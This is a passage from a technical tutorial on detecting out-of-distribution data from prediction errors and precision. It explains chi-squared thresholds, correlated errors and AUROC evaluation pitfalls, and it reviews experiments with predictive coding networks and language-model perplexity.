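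Networks do sometimes predict a high variance instead of correcting a bad prediction. In an example in *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks* (2024), a network trained with the standard likelihood fitted an isolated data point poorly and output high uncertainty there. The likelihood encourages this because the training signal for the mean is proportional to the error divided by the variance, so a high variance weakens the correction. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) proposes multiplying each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the lost signal.

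Mean precision doesn't depend on the new error when the variances come from a network. Its other weakness is that the most precise channels dominate the average. The motor current has a precision of 25, and the vibration sensor has a precision of about 2.8. A tenfold increase in the vibration variance lowers their mean precision by 9%, but a 25% increase in the motor current's variance lowers it by 18%.

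The log variance ratio fixes this, since a tenfold increase adds the same amount in any channel. Its sign also shows whether the variance rose or fell. But like any score based on variance alone, it needs a separate check for constant offsets.

### The chi-squared test

The scores above still need a threshold. For the weighted squared error, we can calculate one without OOD data. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, with zero means and the reference variances, the score follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per channel. For two channels, 5% of familiar steps score above 5.99. The example's score of 5 falls below this threshold, and about 8% of familiar steps score at least as high. For 64 channels, the 5% threshold is about 83.7, or 31% above the expected score of 64.

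Summing over a window makes the test more sensitive to persistent changes. USAFA ECE's *Fault Detection*, a teaching demonstration from the US Air Force Academy, simulates a satellite navigation receiver with 5 meters of measurement noise, where one satellite's signal develops an error that grows by 3 meters per second. The single-step threshold is 3.84, and noise alone crosses it about once in 20 samples, so the fault is hard to detect early on. The threshold for a sum of 30 samples is 43.8, or only 1.46 per sample, and the faulty satellite's sum clearly exceeds it within about 30 to 60 seconds. As with running estimates, longer averaging slows the response.

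The same calculation works for many channels. With *m* channels and *K* steps, the total has *Km* degrees of freedom, as *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) notes for Kalman filters. For the robot and a window of 30 steps, the threshold is only about 5% above the expected value if errors at different steps are independent. If they aren't, the detector can account for the correlations before applying a chi-squared test. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2026) does this with a covariance matrix that covers all the steps of a trajectory.

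Low values are informative too. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average normalized innovation squared by the number of measurements, which should give about 1. A value above 1 means the filter underestimates its errors or has a bias, and a value below 1 means it overestimates them.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) found that the statistic from a learned model closely matched the theoretical chi-square curve on ordinary validation images. Where the match is poor, a designer can instead set the threshold from held-out ID scores, for example at their 95th percentile.

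### Errors that move together

Using a separate precision for each channel amounts to using a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations. Suppose the two errors in the worked example normally have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually have the same sign. The diagonal score is 5 for errors of both (2, 2) and (2, −2). The full formula, *e*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*e*, gives 5.0 for the first pair but 22.8 for the second, because errors with opposite signs are unusual.

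A diagonal score can miss a shift that changes only the correlation between channels. *AP-OOD* gives a toy example in which each familiar sequence has one text embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar sequence has embeddings near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The example shows that averaging the embeddings in each sequence makes the two kinds indistinguishable. If the points were prediction errors, a diagonal score would also fail to separate them, even though it squares the errors before averaging, because each channel has the same mean and variance in both cases and only the sign of the correlation changes. The diagonal score would average 2 for both, whereas the full-covariance score, computed point by point, would average 2 for familiar points and about 200 for unfamiliar ones.

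Ignoring correlations also causes false alarms. If every pair of the robot's 64 errors had a correlation of 0.5, the diagonal score would still average 64 on familiar data, but its standard deviation would rise from about 11 to about 46. About one familiar step in five would exceed the threshold of 83.7, instead of one in 20. *M²AD* (2025), a system for monitoring many sensors, combines the evidence from its channels in a related way. It detected anomalies substantially better when its calibration allowed for dependence between channels than when it used a chi-square calibration.

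The full covariance matrix is harder to estimate. For 64 channels it has 64 variances and 2,016 covariances, and a matrix estimated from fewer than 64 steps has no inverse. Inverting the matrix also gives the most weight to the combinations of channels that vary least, where small estimation errors matter most. *Koopman-theoretic Approach for Identification of Exogenous Anomalies in Nonstationary Time-series Data* (2022) leaves those combinations out of its distance because they are mostly noise. This reduces false alarms, but a shift in one of those combinations would go undetected.

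Using the full covariance can bring only a small gain in practice. *FirstDiff* (2026) scores the noise that a diffusion model predicts, which is not a prediction error. Replacing an unweighted distance with one based on the full covariance raised its average F1, a combined measure of missed anomalies and false alarms, from 92.07% to 92.94%. Some of this gain may come from the variances rather than the correlations, since the unweighted distance used neither.

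### Sums and maxima

A sum pools small increases from many channels, while a maximum responds to one large error. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) scales each sensor's error by its usual spread and uses the largest as the score, because an anomaly may affect only a few sensors or even one. *Prospective Multi-Graph Cohesion for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the same score.

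For 64 independent Gaussian errors, a threshold of about 3.35 standard deviations on the maximum gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The maximum then always catches a single error of 4.5 standard deviations, while the sum catches it slightly less than half the time. If instead the variance rises by 50% in every channel, the sum flags about three-quarters of steps and the maximum about a third.

A detector can use both. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) calculates a p-value for each (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed) and adds up the values of cot(π*p*). A p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318 and one of 0.5 contributes nothing, so strong evidence from either test is usually enough, unless the other test's p-value is very close to 1 and contributes a large negative number.

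For a drone with a robotic arm, *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation* (2026) requires several channels to exceed their thresholds together and caps each weighted squared error before averaging it over time. These choices make isolated measurement errors less likely to trigger an alarm, but the method misses a change that affects only one channel.

The channel with the largest error isn't necessarily the source of the problem. In the satellite demonstration, the faulty signal corrupts the filter's position estimate, which makes the filter's predictions wrong for the healthy satellites too. A model that predicts each of the robot's 64 channels from recent readings of all 64 can spread a sensor fault in the same way.

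### Changes that cancel

Averages over channels can hide opposite changes. If the error variance rises by 50% in one channel and falls by 50% in another, the average weighted squared error stays at 1, its normal value. The average log variance ratio does change in that case, but it stays at its normal value of 0 if one variance quadruples and another falls to a quarter, because the two logarithms cancel.

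Averaging log ratios is equivalent to monitoring the determinant of a diagonal covariance matrix. Ebadi, Chenouri and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes*, explain that the determinant can't detect changes that increase some aspects of the variability and decrease others. They describe an alternative based on a likelihood-ratio test, which for uncorrelated channels sums *r* − log *r* − 1 across channels, where *r* is the current variance divided by the reference variance. This quantity is zero when *r* is 1 and positive otherwise, so changes in different channels can't cancel.

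| Variance ratios in two channels | Average weighted squared error | Average log ratio | Average of *r* − log *r* − 1 | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no change) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 4 and 0.25 | 2.13 | 0 | 1.13 | 4 |

Using the largest ratio also avoids cancellation, but it misses a change in which variances only fall. Because of estimation noise, the estimated ratios are never exactly 1 even on familiar data, so *r* − log *r* − 1 is always slightly positive and the largest of 64 ratios is usually well above 1. The detector therefore has to compare each score with its usual values on ID windows of the same length.

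Errors can also cancel over time, depending on whether the detector squares them before or after averaging. Ilin and colleagues describe both versions. Suppose the motor current gains an offset of 0.1, half its usual standard deviation. Over 30 independent steps, the sum of weighted squared errors averages 37.5, below the threshold of 43.8. If the detector instead averages the errors, squares the result and divides it by the expected variance of that average, the score averages 8.5, above the threshold of 3.84.

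Squaring the errors before summing them detects a change in spread better than averaging them first. If the variance quadruples without an offset, the sum of weighted squares averages 120, far above its threshold. The squared average flags only about a third of windows, because positive and negative errors largely cancel before the squaring.

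## Measuring detection with AUROC

On familiar data, the robot's weighted squared error averages 64 and its log variance ratio averages 0, so we can't tell from their raw values which is the better detector. AUROC can compare them because it depends only on how each score ranks items. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as one of the standard measures for OOD detection.

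### The test procedure

An item is whatever receives one score: a step, a window, a document or a whole episode, meaning one run of a robot or simulation from start to finish. A fair test goes like this:

1. Hold out some ID data that played no part in training the model or computing the reference statistics. Keep whole episodes together, because two halves of one run resemble each other more than two separate runs do.
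2. Choose the OOD domains, and state by what measure each one is near or far.
3. Fix the score, the window length and the direction (whether high or low values count as unfamiliar) before looking at any OOD test scores.
4. Score every ID and OOD item in the same way.
5. Build a ROC curve and report an AUROC for each domain separately.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a test of this kind on a simulated lunar lander. They fitted eight detectors on 30 normal episodes, then collected 20 episodes for each of nine faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control. Each faulty episode lasted up to 500 steps, with the fault beginning at step 166. One of the detectors uses prediction errors. An ensemble of networks outputs probability distributions for the next state, and the detector draws sample predictions from them. Its score is the squared distance between the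 observed state and the nearest sample, without precision weighting.

### Calculating AUROC from six scores

Suppose three ID windows score 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, and three OOD windows score 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1. There are nine pairs of one OOD and one ID window. The OOD score of 0.9 is higher than one ID score, so it adds 1 to the total. The OOD score of 1.3 is higher than two ID scores and ties with the third, so it adds 2.5. The OOD score of 2.1 is higher than all three, so it adds 3. The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.72.

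The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gives the same answer. It plots the share of OOD items flagged against the share of ID items flagged as the threshold falls:

| Flag scores of at least | OOD items flagged | ID items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 1.0 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

If we start at (0, 0) and join the points with straight lines, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.72. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a score unrelated to the shift has an AUROC of 0.5.

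A low AUROC applies only to the score tested, and another score may separate the same data well. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is the item's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. No other score detects more OOD items at any given false-alarm rate. But computing this ratio requires knowing the OOD distribution, so the best score for one new domain may be poor for another.

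### From a gap in means to an AUROC

If the ID and OOD scores are both Gaussian with the same variance, a short formula gives the AUROC. Let *d* be the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score, in standard deviations. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then Gaussian with mean *d* and variance 2, because the two variances add up. The probability that this difference is positive is

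AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below *x*. A *d* of 0.2 gives an AUROC of 0.56, 0.5 gives 0.64, 1 gives 0.76 and 2 gives 0.92.

The formula also shows why AUROCs for windows of different lengths aren't comparable. Averaging *n* independent scores leaves the gap in means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √*n*, which multiplies *d* by √*n*. If a shift has a *d* of 0.2 at each step, its AUROC is 0.56 for single steps but 0.78 for windows of 30 independent steps.

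### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD items tend to score lower than ID items. This happens when a new domain is easier to predict than the training data. In the Gaussian case, a *d* of −0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.36.

Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 0.36 into 0.64, but reporting 0.64 would be misleading because the decision to reverse the sign was based on test labels, which a deployed detector does not have. The reversed score may also fail on other domains. If a score has an AUROC of 0.36 on one domain and 0.90 on another, reversing it gives 0.64 and 0.10.

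Choosing the sign afterwards can make a useless score look informative. With 20 independent ID items and 20 independent OOD items, a random score has an average AUROC of 0.5, but picking the better direction each time raises the average to about 0.57. Software can pick the direction without the user noticing. *Frequently asked questions*, in the documentation for the ROC analysis package pROC, warns that the package's automatic choice of direction produces an average AUROC above 0.5 on randomized data, and recommends setting the direction explicitly.

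A designer can legitimately choose the direction using some OOD domains and then test it on others. A detector can flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, as long as the designer fixes that rule in advance and computes the AUROC from the resulting score.

### Large ratios with poor separation

Researchers sometimes report how many times as high the average score is on OOD data as on in-distribution data. This ratio can be very misleading. *Not Just How Much, But Where* tests a classifier trained on pictures of clothing on Japanese characters, and computes a separate uncertainty score for each clothing class. The score for "bag" was on average 18.9 times as high on the characters as on clothing, but its AUROC was only 0.683. The sum of all ten class scores had a lower ratio, 6.4, but a higher AUROC, 0.735.

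A few high-scoring items can raise an average steeply while barely raising the AUROC. Suppose every ID item scores close to 1. Nine-tenths of the OOD items have the same score distribution as the ID items, and the remaining tenth score 180. The average OOD score is then about 18.9 times the ID average, but the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

The hospital-record result described earlier, where the highest ratio came with the lowest AUROC, has a similar explanation. Both groups of patients had mostly near-zero scores and a long tail of high ones, so the spread within each group was much larger than the difference in means. The same can happen with squared prediction errors, which can also have long tails.

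A small ratio can also occur with a high AUROC. Suppose all the robot's errors are independent and Gaussian, and their variance rises by 10% in all 64 channels. The ratio of average weighted squared errors is then only 1.1, but the AUROC for windows of 30 steps is about 0.98.

### Mixing near and far domains

An AUROC averaged over domains can hide poor detection in some of them. In Mittag and colleagues' test, the prediction-error detector had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but scored only 0.697 when sensor readings arrived late and 0.636 when the lander's movements changed only on steps that used the main engine. No other detector did better on either fault. The average was high because other faults were much easier to detect.

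Even the AUROC for a single fault depends on its severity. For a fault that magnified every movement of the lander, the prediction-error detector's AUROC rose from 0.608 at the lowest severity to 0.927 at the highest. A researcher could report either number as the AUROC for "changed dynamics".

Pooling the OOD items from several domains has the same problem. If every domain uses the same ID items, the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of OOD items in each domain. With 100 items from a near domain at 0.55 and 900 from a far domain at 0.99, the pooled AUROC is 0.95, although the detector barely works on the near domain. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported each domain separately for a language model trained on newspaper text to label each word's grammatical role. With the model's confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for weblogs, whose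 style is closer to that of newspapers.

### Comparisons that reverse

When the ID data also come from several sources, pooling can change which of two scores looks better. Suppose the robot works in two warehouses. Score A is 1 for ID windows and 2 for OOD windows in the first warehouse, and 5 and 6 in the second, so its AUROC within each warehouse is 1. Score B has an AUROC of 0.8 both within each warehouse and when we compare windows from different warehouses.

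If we pool the data, with half from each warehouse, half of the OOD–ID pairs come from the same warehouse, and score A ranks them all correctly. It also correctly ranks the quarter of pairs that match an OOD window from the second warehouse with an ID window from the first. It misranks the remaining quarter, which match an OOD window from the first warehouse with an ID window from the second. Its pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, below score B's 0.8. If 90% of the data came from the first warehouse, score A's AUROC would be 0.91, again higher than score B's.

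*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026), from which this example is adapted, reports such reversals in real data. It compares 35 uncertainty scores for a language model on four question-answering tasks. The scores were used to detect wrong answers rather than OOD inputs, but the calculation is the same. In 239 of the 595 pairs of scores, one score had the higher AUROC on all four tasks. In 66 of those 239, the other score had the higher AUROC for some mixture of the tasks.

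In one pair, the first score had a higher AUROC than the second by at least 0.014 on every task and by 0.080 when the tasks had equal weight, but its AUROC was 0.079 lower with a different mixture of tasks. This kind of reversal was rarer in the test on corrupted images. In 14 comparisons there, one score had the higher AUROC on all 15 types of corruption. The test found a reversal of at least 0.05 in one of these comparisons, ruled out a reversal in ten, and was inconclusive for the other three.

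Replacing each score with its rank within its own task removed all 66 reversals. For the robot, separate reference statistics for each warehouse would have a similar effect by putting the scores on a common scale. Reversals of this kind also require the mixture of ID data to vary. If the ID items stay the same and one score has a higher AUROC than another on every OOD domain, it also has a higher pooled AUROC for every mixture of those domains, because the pooled AUROC is then a weighted average of the AUROCs for the individual domains.

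### Length, timing and noise

A high AUROC doesn't show what the score responds to. If the OOD documents are longer than the ID documents, a sum of squared errors will be higher for them even if each word is just as predictable. Averaging over words removes that difference, but averages over long documents vary less than averages over short ones, which changes how much the two sets of scores overlap.

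Timing can also inflate AUROC. Mittag and colleagues took normal episodes with no fault and labeled everything from step 166 onward as faulty. A sound comparison should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The prediction-error detector and four others had values between 0.64 and 0.68, and a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge reached 0.812. These detectors' scores tended to rise during a normal landing, so any test that compared late faulty steps with early normal ones would overstate how well they detect faults.

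The researchers therefore compared each faulty episode with a normal episode from the same random seed, using only the steps after step 166 in both. The trajectory-divergence detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while the prediction-error detector's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. Most of the prediction-error detector's apparent ability to detect faults was real, but the trajectory-divergence detector had mostly been distinguishing early steps from late ones.

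Differences in sensor noise also need a control. Suppose the robot's logs from a new building come from a newer, noisier vibration sensor, and the AUROC is 0.9. Installing the new sensor in the home warehouse and comparing its logs with the old sensor's logs from there would show how much of the result comes from the building. If that comparison also gives an AUROC of 0.9, the original result may be due entirely to the sensor.

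### Confidence intervals by document or episode

At ten steps a second, an hour of the robot's log contains nearly 36,000 overlapping windows of 30 steps, but only 1,200 that don't overlap. Neighboring windows share 29 of their 30 steps. Treating all 36,000 as independent barely changes the AUROC, but can make its confidence interval about √30, or 5.5, times too narrow. Even the 1,200 non-overlapping windows may share the same floor, load and battery charge, so often only whole runs can be treated as independent.

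A *cluster bootstrap* takes this into account. For the robot, it works as follows:

1. Draw ID episodes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and do the same for OOD episodes.
2. Keep all the windows from each episode drawn, and count them twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the AUROC.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

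*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples patients, keeping all the images of each patient together. Mittag and colleagues resample pairs of a faulty episode and its matching normal one.

The choice of resampling unit can decide whether an AUROC result is convincing. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) tests whether OpenAI's GPT-4o recognizes passages from books published before its training cutoff better than passages from later books. This is a test for memorized training data rather than a new domain, but the statistics are the same. The AUROC for single paragraphs was about 0.63. Resampling the roughly 11,000 paragraphs gave a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.65, while resampling the 24 books they came from gave 0.504 to 0.750, which barely excludes the chance value of 0.5.

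Only five of those books were published after the cutoff, and the small size of that group limits how accurately the AUROC can be estimated. When the researchers averaged the scores within each book, the AUROC rose to 0.79, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.96. They also shuffled the book labels 5,000 times, and about one shuffle in 20 gave a book-level AUROC of 0.75 or higher. A value that would be impressive for thousands of independent items can therefore occur by chance with 24 books.

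A single doubtful item also affects the AUROC more in a small set. Draft chapters of two of the five "later" books were online before the cutoff, so the model may have trained on them. Leaving out one of the two raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86.

Adding documents from the same domains narrows the interval but does not make the result apply to other domains. The interval also does not cover differences between training runs, which researchers have to measure by training the model several times.

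### Why AUROC doesn't set an alarm threshold

Multiplying every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but multiplies any suitable threshold by ten. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore need very different thresholds, and a detector with a high AUROC can perform badly with the wrong threshold.

The prediction-error detector in the lunar lander test had the best average AUROC but the slowest alarms. It took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, with episodes that had no alarm recorded as 334, the maximum. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal data. Scores during a fault were usually higher than normal scores at the same moment, but they often stayed below the threshold until late in the episode.

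A lower threshold causes more false alarms. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested detectors that compare video frames from a surveillance camera with normal frames from the same dataset. Their scores measure distance, not prediction error, and their average AUROC was 0.704. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the unusual frames, the median false-alarm rate was about 26,400 an hour, or about seven a second in video running at ten frames a second.

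To set a threshold from held-out ID scores, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use *conformal p-values*. For a new item, the conformal p-value is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration scores).

If 9 of 999 calibration items score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 10/1000, or 0.01. A detector that flags p-values of 0.01 or less will flag at most 1% of ID items, averaged over possible calibration sets, if the new items are independent of the calibration data and have the same distribution. Overlapping windows violate the independence assumption. Magesh and colleagues point out that guaranteeing the share of OOD items detected requires some knowledge of the OOD distribution.

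### The false-positive rate at 95% detection

The *false-positive rate at 95% detection*, or FPR95, is the share of ID items that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the OOD items. It corresponds to a single point on the ROC curve. Lower is better, and a useless score has an FPR95 of 95%. Finding the threshold requires labeled OOD items, so FPR95 can be used to evaluate a detector but not to set its threshold for an unknown shift.

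Some researchers fix the false-alarm rate instead. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of OOD items detected when the detector flags 5% of ID items. For Gaussian scores with equal variance, both measures follow from *d*:

| *d* | AUROC | ID flagged at 95% detection (FPR95) | OOD detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% | 13% |
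| 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 64% |

Real scores often don't fit this pattern, so AUROC alone doesn't determine FPR95. In the lunar lander test, a detector that estimates how common each state is had the best AUROC for the stuck engine control, 0.919. The prediction-error detector had the best AUROC for magnified movements, 0.927. These AUROCs are almost equal, but the FPR95 was 51% for the first detector and 17% for the second.

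"FPR95" also has two meanings. *What Information Matters?* (2026) uses the definition above, while *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses it for the share of OOD items that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID items. The two values are equal when ID and OOD scores are Gaussian with the same variance, but they can otherwise differ widely. If ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the first definition gives 90% and the second gives 43%.

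### When shifts are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD items are, although this affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose the robot uses the detector with a *d* of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92 to score 10,000 separate 30-step windows, a little over eight hours of work, and that 1% of them, or 100 windows, are OOD.

At 95% detection, the detector flags 95 of the OOD windows and 36% of the 9,900 ID windows, or about 3,560 false alarms. Only 2.6% of its alarms are correct. If half of the windows were OOD, as in many benchmarks, about 73% of the alarms would be correct with the same threshold and AUROC.

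Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the alarms correct, but the detector misses more OOD windows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it catches 64 of the 100 OOD windows and raises 495 false alarms, so about 11% of its alarms are correct. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it catches only 37 and raises 99 false alarms, so 27% are correct.

For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under a second curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of OOD items detected. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on how common OOD items are in the test set, so it predicts performance in deployment only if OOD items are about as common there.

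## What experiments show for distant and nearby domains

To test precision directly as a detector, researchers could run a predictive model on familiar data and on several new domains, track the error variance in each dimension, and compute an AUROC from the drop in precision alone. We found no published experiment that does this with predictive coding networks, language models or world models (models that predict how an environment will change). Such an experiment may exist, but the hypothesis that precision falls in new domains remains largely untested.

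Wong tracked a running precision, and Shaj and colleagues computed one inside a language model, but neither tested it as a detector. Slightly more evidence exists on precision as a fixed weight. In Or's pushing task, for example, scaling the error by its usual spread slightly lowered the AUROC, but the unfamiliar windows were disturbed versions of the same task, not data from a new domain.

Experiments on raw prediction error are still relevant to the hypothesis. If the errors average zero on familiar data, their variance can't rise in a new domain unless the average squared error rises too.

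### Variance outside the training range

Perski's bachelor's thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning via Predictive Coding* (2026), comes closest to testing whether a predictive coding network's own variance rises on unfamiliar inputs. Networks learned the curve *y* = *x*³ from 20 noisy points with *x* between −4 and 4, and Perski then examined their outputs for *x* from −6 to 6. Every precision inside the networks stayed fixed at one, so the variance had to come from something added to them.

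One method added random Gaussian noise to the hidden units, ran the network 50 times on each input and measured the variance of the 50 outputs. This variance was no larger outside the training range than inside it. With one hidden layer, the noise enters after the last nonlinear step, so the output variance is the noise variance times the sum of the squared output weights, which doesn't depend on the input *x*. With three hidden layers, a network trained by backpropagation, the standard training method, still had nearly constant variance, while the predictive coding network stopped fitting the curve at all once the noise was large enough.

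Another method gave the network a second output that forecast the variance, trained with the Gaussian likelihood. Inside the training range, its forecasts were about as well calibrated as the noise method's best result, but they didn't rise outside that range. Perski attributes this to the training objective, which doesn't reward a rise there. However, the noise in the training data had the same variance everywhere, so a constant forecast was correct. The test therefore can't show how a network would extrapolate after learning a variance that changes with the input.

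Only dropout, which multiplies the hidden units by random factors, produced a variance that grew outside the range. The variance grew because the disturbance scales with the units' activity, which was higher for larger inputs. An unfamiliar input that produces little activity would therefore not raise the variance.

Precision can still be used to weight prediction errors when the variance is constant, even though a fall in precision can't then signal unfamiliar inputs. The noise in this example has a standard deviation of 3. If a network continues the curve in a straight line from *x* = 4, where the slope is 48, it predicts 160 at *x* = 6, but the true value is 216. The error of 56 is nearly 19 standard deviations, so its precision-weighted square is about 350, compared with the usual average of 1. Perski did not compute such a score or an AUROC, and lists a network with a learned precision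 in every layer as future work.

### Raw errors in predictive coding networks

Li and colleagues, whose network matched human memory for images, also ran a test closer to a change of domain. They trained a three-layer network on 100 images of handwritten 4s, then measured the squared errors in each layer for the same 4s, new 4s, 5s and 9s.

If each digit counts as a domain and distance is measured by similarity of pixels and edges, the 9s are near the 4s and the 5s are farther away. The 5s produced high errors in every layer. In a fully connected version of the network, the 9s produced almost the same errors as the 4s, though the top layer separated them somewhat better. New 4s and 9s were also easier to tell apart in a version where each first-layer unit connected to only a small patch of the image. How well raw errors separate near domains can therefore depend on the network's wiring and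 on which layer the errors come from.

The bottom layer also separated the new 4s from the 4s in the training set. The gap was about 2 on a standard measure of separation, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92 if both sets of errors were Gaussian with equal variance. The gap was close to zero in the top layer. Both sets of 4s come from the same distribution, so the bottom layer was detecting whether the network had been trained on that exact image. A detector that took its reference statistics from the training images would raise false alarms on ordinary new 4s. Measuring those statistics on held-out 4s would avoid this.

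Cardoni and Leroux (2026), in *Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting*, tested changes that are visible only over time. Their network predicted the next frame of a video in which a digit moved diagonally across a black background, and the score was the mean squared error over the pixels. At frame 635, they reversed the motion in one or both directions or swapped the digit for another. After a reversal, each frame still looks ordinary, so the new domain is near when judged by single frames, but the old predictions of movement are wrong.

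The error also spiked whenever the digit bounced off a wall, both before and after the change. A threshold low enough to catch a small change in motion might therefore also flag familiar bounces. Cardoni and Leroux ran 100 simulations for each type of change but didn't calculate an AUROC, because they wanted to show that the network could keep learning and treat the new motion as normal.

### Perplexity on five kinds of text

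For language models, the usual measure of prediction error is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Each prediction yields one number, so there are no separate dimensions with precisions to track.

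*AP-OOD* includes a test of perplexity with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile. The Pile is a large collection of mostly English text that includes medical papers, court opinions, computer code, chat logs and web pages. Text from the Pile served as the ID data, and five other collections as OOD data:

| Dataset | Contents | AUROC of perplexity | OOD texts flagged at 5% false alarms | AUROC of embedding distance |
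|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Tweets | 0.99 | 97% | 0.98 |
| Covid | Articles about long COVID | 0.90 | 31% | 0.76 |
| Clinical | Hospital records | 0.86 | 35% | 0.76 |
| 4Chan | Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.65 | 27% | 0.35 |
| Reports | Companies' annual reports, 1993–2020 | 0.48 | 13% | 0.55 |

The AUROCs are not a simple scale of how far each domain's subject matter is from the Pile's. The Pile contains a great many medical papers, so the long-COVID articles should be among the nearest by subject, yet their AUROC is 0.90. Annual reports are not one of the Pile's main components, but perplexity did not separate them from the Pile at all.

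The last column gives a different measure, the Mahalanobis distance between a text's average embedding (the model's internal summary of it) and the average for the training data. The formula weights by an inverse covariance matrix, as a full precision-weighted error would, but applies the weights to embeddings instead of prediction errors. By this measure, 4Chan and the annual reports are nearest to the Pile and Twitter is farthest. A second method, based on the distance to the nearest training examples, puts the five datasets in the same order. Perplexity works worst on the two nearest datasets and best on the farthest, which fits the idea that near domains are harder to detect. But this pattern comes from five datasets and one model, and the same network computed both the perplexities and the embeddings.

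The shortness of tweets may also contribute to the 0.99, because a language model has little context for the opening words of any text and predicts them poorly. Comparing tweets with Pile passages of the same length would show how much of the 0.99 comes from the style and content of tweets.

Perplexity has a much higher AUROC on the long-COVID articles (0.90) than on 4Chan (0.65), but a threshold that flags 5% of the Pile flags nearly the same share of both, 31% of the articles and 27% of the 4Chan posts. Most of the articles were harder to predict than typical text from the Pile but easier than its hardest 5%. The Pile is so varied that it probably contains some text that is very hard to predict, which raises the threshold.

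The annual reports show the opposite pattern. Perplexity flagged 13% of them, whereas a random score would flag 5%. Since the AUROC was still only 0.48, many of the other reports must have been easier to predict than typical text from the Pile. An AUROC near 0.5 can therefore come from a mixture of unusually hard and unusually easy items, so it doesn't show that the new domain has the same errors as the old one.

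### Perplexity of generated summaries and translations

*AP-OOD* also tests perplexity on models that summarize and translate. These results need separate treatment because the perplexity is computed on text the model itself generates. No correct summary or translation is available for comparison, so the score measures the model's confidence in its own output rather than its error in predicting observed data.

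The summarization model was trained on BBC news articles. Its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.53 on articles from 38 other news publications, 0.83 on Reddit posts, and 0.78 on casual dialogues. If distance is measured by genre, the news collections are near and the conversational ones are far, and perplexity worked as a detector only on the far ones.

Translation from English to French gave less consistent results. The AUROC was 0.91 for both computing texts and film subtitles, 0.73 for medical texts and 0.72 for the Koran. Three sets of news texts ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, and legal texts had the lowest score, 0.45.

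Perplexity did better on average for translation, at 0.72, than for summarization, at 0.64. *AP-OOD* attributes this to aleatoric uncertainty. A sentence has few good translations, so uncertainty about the next word suggests that the sentence is unfamiliar. An article has many equally good summaries, so the model is uncertain about the next word even when the article is familiar. A robot would have the same problem in an environment where many different next readings are plausible, because errors would already be high on ID data and any further rise would be harder to detect.

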